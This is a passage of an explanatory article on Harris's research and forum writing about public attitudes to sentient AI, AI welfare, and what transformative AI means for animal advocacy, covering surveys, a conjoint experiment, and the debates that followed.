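
The wording of the questions may have encouraged some of that concern. Describing an AI as sentient means respondents don't have to decide whether it is, which is the hardest question, and people tend to agree with statements that sound kind. The survey also never defined "moral circle".

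A later wave gives some idea of how much the wording mattered. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compares answers about sentient AIs with answers to the same questions about AIs in general, which a different sample answered in 2023. 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, compared with 56% for AIs in general, and support for legal rights was 38% compared with 27%, so sentience evidently matters to people. But 56% is still three times the share who thought any existing AI was sentient, which suggests that many people use "respect" in a sense that doesn't depend on feelings.

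ChatGPT came out between the 2021 and 2023 survey waves, but general attitudes towards sentient AIs hardly changed. Support for legal rights was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2023, and belief that sentient AI already existed stayed at just under a fifth. However, people became more concerned about particular kinds of AI, such as companion robots and personal assistants. Support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58% to 62%, though the increase narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. By late 2024, support for a ban was 66%.

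### Which AIs people would rather not harm

Ladak led an experiment, with Harris and Anthis as co-authors, on which features of an AI make people think it would be wrong to harm it. They recruited 1,163 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They presented the results in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

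The study was a conjoint experiment, a method from market research that measures how much each feature of a product affects people's choices. Each participant saw 13 pairs of imaginary AIs and chose which one in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. The AIs varied on 11 features, of which each participant saw only seven.

In one pair, both AIs were highly autonomous and somewhat intelligent. One had a robot-like body and a somewhat complex program, cooperated with humans to a great extent, made no moral judgements, and was the subject of scientific experiments. The other had a human-like body and a simple program, cooperated somewhat, made some moral judgements, and was a social companion.

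If you choose the companion, nobody can tell from that one choice whether its body, its morals or its job was the reason. But the researchers set the features at random across more than 30,000 descriptions, so when they compared how often people chose AIs with and without a given feature, the other differences averaged out.

| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
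|---|---|
| Moral judgement | 23.7 |
| Emotion expression | 22.1 |
| Emotion recognition | 18.4 |
| Cooperation | 17.6 |
| Human-like body, compared with no body | 15.9 |
| Damage avoidance | 12.2 |
| Human language | 11.3 |
| Autonomy | 10.6 |
| Complexity | 9.1 |
| Social purpose, compared with three other purposes | 8.2 to 11.5 |
| Intelligence, "to a great extent" compared with "somewhat" | 8.4 |

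Unless the table says otherwise, the figures compare having a feature "to a great extent" with not having it at all. People were 23.7 percentage points more likely to choose an AI that acted on moral judgements to a great extent than one that did not do so at all. Since they had to choose one AI from every pair, this means a split of roughly 62% to 38%. Even someone who thought it was fine to harm either AI had to pick one, so the experiment shows how AIs rank against each other but not how many people care about them or how much.

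Ladak and colleagues put moral judgement and emotion expression in the strongest group, and emotion recognition, cooperation and a human-like body in the middle. They did not rank intelligence because it had only two levels. The rest were weaker.

Four of the top five features concern how well an AI gets on with people. Earlier research had mostly found that people care about beings that seem able to feel. Ladak and colleagues suggested that AI is different because people see it as a threat to their jobs, identity and survival, so they give it moral consideration only if it seems to mean well.

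This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not measure whether participants felt threatened. People may instead think it is worse to harm the good than the bad, as they often do with other humans. Emotion expression also does not fit this explanation well, because it is one of the most obvious signs that something can feel. However, trying to avoid damage can also be a sign of feeling, and it had only about half the effect of moral judgement.

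Whatever the explanation, the ranking supports Harris's worry about artificial minds that nobody can see. Even if it were suffering, a subroutine that has no body and never expresses emotion or cooperates with anyone would score low in this experiment.

The source of the sample is another reason for caution. In late 2024 the Sentience Institute gave the AIMS survey to 1,510 people from Prolific and 1,099 people from a sample that matched the national population more closely. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found significant differences between the two groups on 82% of the questions. Prolific users showed less moral concern for AI and saw it as less risky, and 57% of them supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 66% in the national sample. Age, politics and experience with AI did not reliably explain these differences.

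This doesn't overturn the ranking, because a group can care less about AIs overall and still care about the same features. But if people favour well-meaning AIs because they feel threatened, those features should have an even larger effect in the general population, which sees more risk. Repeating the experiment with a national sample would test both the ranking and this explanation.

### Later use and criticism

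Researchers still use the 2021 review to describe what scholars think, sometimes more cautiously than Harris and Anthis did. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) cites the review's 192 scores as showing that articles tended "somewhat" towards support for future moral standing, and describes experts as divided. Its summary is better than Harris and Anthis's "widespread agreement", given whom their search missed.

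*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites the conjoint experiment and lists autonomous decision-making among four features that drive moral consideration, although Ladak and colleagues put autonomy in the group of features with the weakest effects. The paper also cites the experiment as evidence that people judge AIs by relationships and behaviour rather than verified consciousness. But Ladak and colleagues deliberately described the AIs only by their behaviour and other outward features, because some people believe machines can never feel. Participants could not choose a verifiably conscious AI, so their choices cannot show that consciousness matters less to them.

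Much of the gap in evidence that Harris and Anthis identified remains. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes empirical research on the moral consideration of AI as relatively sparse and notes that research on AIs as moral agents has outpaced it. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) lists the relative importance of an AI's features as an open question. The conjoint experiment answers only part of that question, because participants judged which AIs it is wrong to harm, not which ones are sentient.

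*Artificial Persons* (2026) reports that philosophers still mostly treat sentience as the main basis for moral status. It argues that AI systems might also qualify as persons, and that persons deserve more than sentience alone would justify. If that view becomes widely accepted, Harris's focus on suffering will cover only part of what people might owe to machines.

Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026), in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, renew the objection that robot rights distract from the harm AI already does to people. They accept that the moral status of machines is a legitimate question, so better evidence that scholars take it seriously would not answer their objection. They are less clear about whether the work draws attention away from those people. They write that moral concern is "redirected" towards hypothetical machines, but also that their criteria do not assume that attention to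 one problem displaces attention to the other.

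## Views on AI since leaving the Sentience Institute

Since leaving the institute in 2022, Harris has published his views on AI mostly in posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the early posts, he applied lessons from animal advocacy and social movements to the risks of advanced AI. By August 2025, he was also telling animal advocates that they should change their plans because of AI.

### Corporate campaigns and tests for malevolence

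In *Corporate campaigns work*, Harris (2023) argued that people worried about AI should put organised pressure on the companies that build it. His main evidence was that animal charities had won about 3,000 animal welfare policies from companies in ten years. Among companies that had promised to give up eggs from caged hens by a date that had since passed, 88% had done so. He also cited his own case studies, which found that opponents of the death penalty had disrupted the supply of lethal injection drugs and that pressure had probably hastened Starbucks's move into Fair Trade. AI safety already had expert institutes and a few tiny protest groups, one of which had collected 38 signatures for a petition. Harris thought it lacked anything in between, such as charities with full-time staff who would negotiate with particular companies and embarrass them if they refused to change.

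Tyler Johnston, who had just left a job in corporate campaigns at The Humane League to explore this idea, replied that companies give in when fighting a campaign costs more than agreeing to its demands. Cage-free eggs add a modest, predictable amount to the price of one ingredient. An AI company that slows down might lose an enormous market, so campaigners would have to threaten it with enormous damage. Harris answered that a close race also makes companies vulnerable, because even small setbacks become expensive, and that a firm with many products, like Microsoft, may be easier to hurt than OpenAI.

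Johnston accepted the point about the race. But the race helps campaigners only if the damage they can do to their targets grows faster than what those targets would lose by giving in, and both grow with the value of winning.

The following spring, Harris took up David Althaus and Tobias Baumann's argument that narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic leaders could do lasting harm, especially with advanced AI. In *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks* (Harris, 2024), he made the case for cheat-proof tests of these traits. (X-risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential.) He suggested that political parties and AI companies could use the tests to screen candidates, and that effective altruist organisations could try them first. He noted that governments already vet people for security clearances, and that American agencies use lie detectors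 even though they are unreliable. He described the post as closer to a "braindump" than to research, and deliberately made the optimistic case.

Lie detectors are an awkward precedent. Suppose that 1% of candidates are malevolent and a test classifies 90% of people correctly. Among 1,000 candidates, it would catch nine of the ten malevolent ones but also flag 99 of the other 990, so more than 90% of those flagged would be innocent. Harris suggested that employers could treat a result as one piece of information rather than a strict cutoff. That would help, but a flag that is usually wrong could still ruin someone's chances.

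William McAuliffe, whose doctoral research was on this kind of measurement, objected that tests that are harder to cheat are also much noisier, so tests that are easier to cheat often predict better. McAuliffe added that psychologists had worked on the problem for years, so it was hardly neglected. Another commenter, Clare_Diane, agreed that questionnaires were not useful for screening but replied that almost no jobs requiring a security clearance use tests of malevolence that candidates can't manipulate. That may be because nobody has made one that works.

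### Six responses to transformative AI

Harris (2025) argued in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* that AI could drastically change society by about 2030, and that animal advocates who accept this should change what they do. The piece is the fullest statement of his views and began as an impromptu talk at a meeting about AI, animals and digital minds.

He gave several reasons for the date. The computing power used to train notable AI systems had doubled every six months since 2010, and more computing power had reliably produced more capable systems. The newest models succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a person an hour, and if the trend continued, models would manage projects lasting several weeks by 2028. The heads of the top AI companies expected human-level AI within a few years, and the dates by which forecasting groups and expert polls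 gave it a 25% chance of arriving often fell between 2026 and 2032.

The company heads have an interest in saying so, but the trend in task length has continued. By late 2026, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Harris accepted that progress could still stall, or that regulation or sabotage could slow it. His argument required only a real possibility of transformative AI, which the evidence supports.

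He offered six possible responses:

1. **Optimise for immediate results.** Advocates could choose work that helps animals very quickly. Harris's example was the Shrimp Welfare Project, which works with farmers on more humane slaughter.
2. **Predict the changes and prepare for them.** AI might make cultivated meat, grown from cells without raising an animal, cheaper than ordinary meat. Advocates could work now to prevent bans on it, or seek laws against factory farms on other planets.
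3. **Make AIs or their controllers care more about animals.** Advocates could write training data that shows concern for animals, propose principles for AI companies to train their models on, or help sympathetic people get jobs at those companies.
4. **Build capacity.** Organisations could save money, learn about transformative AI and stay flexible enough to act at decisive moments.
5. **Move to AI welfare.**
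6. **Move to "all-inclusive" AI safety.** Advocates could stop focusing on animals and try to make transformative AI go well for all sentient life.

Harris mostly left open which of these was best, but he begged advocates not to carry on as before. He thought some did so because they hadn't grasped the situation or didn't know how to respond, and others because they wanted to justify their existing plans. In a footnote, he made exceptions for people who had considered the evidence and disagreed, and for those unusually well placed to do work that pays off later. He doubted that many advocates who accepted the argument belonged in the second group, because willingness to act on it was itself a rare advantage.

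That last step is hasty, because a 25% chance of transformative AI by the early 2030s leaves a 75% chance that ordinary campaigns will have longer to work. A movement could reasonably shift some people to AI work and keep many others in their current roles. Harris's argument applies better to a movement in which hardly anyone has switched to AI work than to each individual campaigner.

He was least optimistic about prioritising immediate results. This differs from carrying on as before, because many corporate campaigns take three to five years to change anything, which would be too slow. Harris considered this strategy valid for people who think nobody can predict or influence what happens after transformative AI arrives. But he worried that it would make abolishing factory farming before then less likely, and for a longtermist the effects of abolition matter far more than a few years of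 reduced suffering. He acknowledged that working towards abolition was riskier and might achieve nothing if transformative AI arrived first.

Harris had followed his own advice. He wrote that after more than a decade as an animal advocate, including years of full-time work on farmed animals, he had shifted his career towards AI safety and governance, AI welfare, and building the effective altruism movement.

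### Would today's gains for animals last?

A month before Harris's essay, the animal charity Anima International had asked for advice on the same question. In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West (2025) concluded after two or three days' work that radical changes to animal advocacy were not yet warranted. Both mostly thought about AI and did not work in animal welfare.

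They agreed with Harris about how much AI might change. They expected little about the world to be the same by 2035, so they distrusted plans to help animals beyond that point. They asked, for example, why anyone should expect McDonald's to keep a promise to buy cage-free eggs after AI has upended the economy, or even to still exist. They thought advocates should give roughly no value to such later effects without a specific reason to think they would survive the upheaval.

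This rule makes a large difference to the estimated value of ordinary campaigns. An earlier estimate of Anima International's work in Poland was based on corporate promises staying relevant for a median of 37 years. A discount for AI, which Vaintrob and West called oversimplified, cut this to nine. Vasco Grilo, a commenter, applied the same reasoning to the Shrimp Welfare Project, assuming that a donation takes about 1.6 years to help any shrimp and that its benefits then last ten years. Ignoring benefits after the fifth year leaves 34% of the original value, and ignoring those after the tenth leaves 84%.

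So the two positions are closer than their conclusions suggest. Someone who applied this discounting would drop many slow campaigns, which is the first of Harris's six responses. Harris quoted the rule in describing that response, thanked both authors for comments on his draft, and endorsed several of their suggestions for building capacity. He was more hopeful than they were about finding work that would still matter after transformative AI.

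Vaintrob and West thought research should look for laws that might become permanent. For instance, the American government buys surplus farm products, and if AI enforced a rule like that, animal farms could keep running after people had stopped eating the meat. They were warier of giving AIs values that favour animals. West pointed to a declaration that every being has a right not to have its genetic structure modified in ways that threaten its integrity or healthy functioning. An AI that enforced this forever might prevent people from breeding farm animals that feel less pain. Harris also saw risks in this kind of work, though he was thinking more of alienating AI researchers or provoking a public backlash.

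Lewis Bollard, who runs grantmaking for farmed animals at Open Philanthropy, thought the review discounted the future too heavily. In three of the six futures he set out for 2050, the cage-free promise might still matter: AI changes the world but McDonald's survives, AI turns out to be about as important as the internet, or nobody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. West replied that companies already use a 40% rise in egg prices as an excuse to abandon their promises, and that an upended global order would give them an even better excuse. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, put the chance that no physical humans would be left at about 65%, mostly because everyone would be dead. A third, zdgroff, thought it more likely than not that AGI's impact would take more than ten years to arrive or would be less radical.

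These numbers are guesses, but they show that the disagreement is about how much the world will change by 2040. People have good reason to keep campaigning for hens if they expect the world to still be recognisable then, but they need another plan if they expect it to be much stranger.

Some critics go further and argue that factory farming could not survive transformative AI. *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* (2026) argues that the only plausible futures are one in which AI progress slows down and one in which superintelligent AI makes the world radically strange. On this view, advocates who expect AI to perfect cultivated meat but leave today's farm lobbies in place are treating a general intelligence as if it were only a research tool. *AI probably won’t make factory farms obsolete* argues instead that people strongly prefer food that seems natural and that AI might strengthen this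 preference, so predicting that people will give up meat by default means assuming that future humans will differ from present ones. A commenter on that post wrote that effective altruists outside animal welfare tend to be nearly certain that AI will end factory farming, while most of those inside it consider the risk of its survival unacceptably high. The commenter suggested that one likely reason for this difference is that animal advocates want to think their work is still important.

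Harris partly agrees that factory farming may disappear. In another footnote, he wrote that he was not very worried about it spreading to other planets, because he expected most future "humans" to be digital people, who would not need farms. This is in tension with his view that abolishing factory farming before transformative AI is so important for the long-term future. Even if farms would disappear anyway, abolition could still matter because a society that chose to end them might also treat artificial minds better. That depends on concern for one kind of being spreading to others, which Harris listed as an open question in 2021.

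Karen Singleton suggested in a comment on Harris's essay that he had focused too much on particular technologies, and that AI might also force societies to rewrite basic economic rules, including those that treat animals as commodities. Harris asked what this would mean in practice and thought it could fit within his existing responses. Singleton proposed including animal welfare in any new measures of economic value.

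### AI welfare and a research-first approach

In 2021 Harris assumed that most artificial sentient beings would live in the very distant future. By 2025 he thought AIs could soon become sentient, vastly outnumber animals and suffer on a large scale. He also thought some advocates might do more good by helping AIs instead of animals. If he is right, people have reason to do this work even if they reject longtermism, a possibility he had allowed for in 2021.

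But Harris's evidence was about what AI can do, and finishing a week's programming doesn't show that a model feels anything. He gave no separate reason to expect sentience soon. The possible number of sentient AIs is still large enough to justify research, which could show whether there are any to help.

As in 2021, Harris wanted research to come before mass campaigning. He praised the approach of Eleos AI, an AI welfare research organisation, and New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, because the field was young and clumsy efforts could easily backfire. He still saw a role for animal advocates in research, in building the field, and in communicating with policymakers, AI companies or the public, perhaps alongside researchers. He invited organisations seriously considering this work to contact him for his unpublished thoughts on priorities and risks.

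The field of artificial sentience had grown since Harris's first essays on it, as almost nobody was working on it in 2021. In an April 2023 forum post, he publicised an open letter calling for work on AI to include consciousness research. In August 2025 he named two serious organisations in the field and said that funders might support credible new projects. That summer the group AI for Animals was changing its name to Sentient Futures, which its representative Constance Li said better reflected its aim of making the future go well for all sentient beings.

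Researchers have also continued to publish on the subject, including the work from 2025 and 2026 on how society might respond to sentient AI and whether AIs could be persons. But few institutions are involved, the evidence is still sparse, and Harris called the work early-stage.

### Forecasts and doubts in 2026

The works Harris recommended to animal advocates in 2025 included *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027 and an AI arms race between the United States and China. The essay had influenced Harris's views, so in March 2026 he checked how accurate its predictions had been so far.

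In *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) left the analysis to AI. Anthropic's Claude compared the main claims with evidence it found on the web, and Google's Gemini twice looked for weaknesses in the result. Harris wrote the prompts, chose the framing and revised the presentation.

| Subject | Verdict in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Spending on infrastructure, and efficiency of algorithms | Ahead of the predictions |
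| Performance on benchmarks | Broadly as predicted, but without the expected "shocking leap" |
| AI agents | Tool use on track; no "drop-in coworker" yet |
| Annualised AI revenue | At most $60 billion, against $100 billion predicted by mid-2026 |
| Government response | Behind the predictions |
| Safety and security | About as inadequate as Aschenbrenner described |
| AGI by 2027 | Unresolved, but more credible than six months earlier |

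The forum user huw objected that Harris had underplayed the arms race central to Aschenbrenner's argument, and saw no evidence that one was happening. Harris agreed about the emphasis and added a section on China and the United States. According to the new section, Aschenbrenner correctly predicted fiercer competition and Chinese espionage but failed to foresee China's own innovations and the success of open-source models. Harris said his views were not developed enough to answer huw's other points, so he posted Claude's reply.

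Another user, Linch, thought it harsh to call revenue the clearest miss when the prediction was off by less than a factor of two and mid-2026 had not yet arrived. Harris changed the wording.

These corrections show a weakness in the method, because a second AI model may catch factual mistakes but is less likely to notice that the person who set the task has left out a central question. When a reader pointed Harris to an earlier review of the same predictions, he said it looked more careful than his. *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard*, which grew out of a comment on Harris's post, later judged three predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to grade.

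Harris may also have helped write *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), which argues that the worst futures could come from AI that faithfully obeys fanatics. The post appears in his list under David Althaus's name, which suggests but does not prove that Harris co-wrote it.

Later in 2026, Harris considered in a forum discussion how AI safety work might do harm. He wrote that future life might contain more suffering than happiness, in which case work that helps humanity survive and spread could make things worse. He also raised the possibility that AI might be very beneficial and its dangers easy to overcome, in which case efforts to make it safe could do more harm than good. He conceded that some of his reasons mattered less to someone who cared only about the long-term future.
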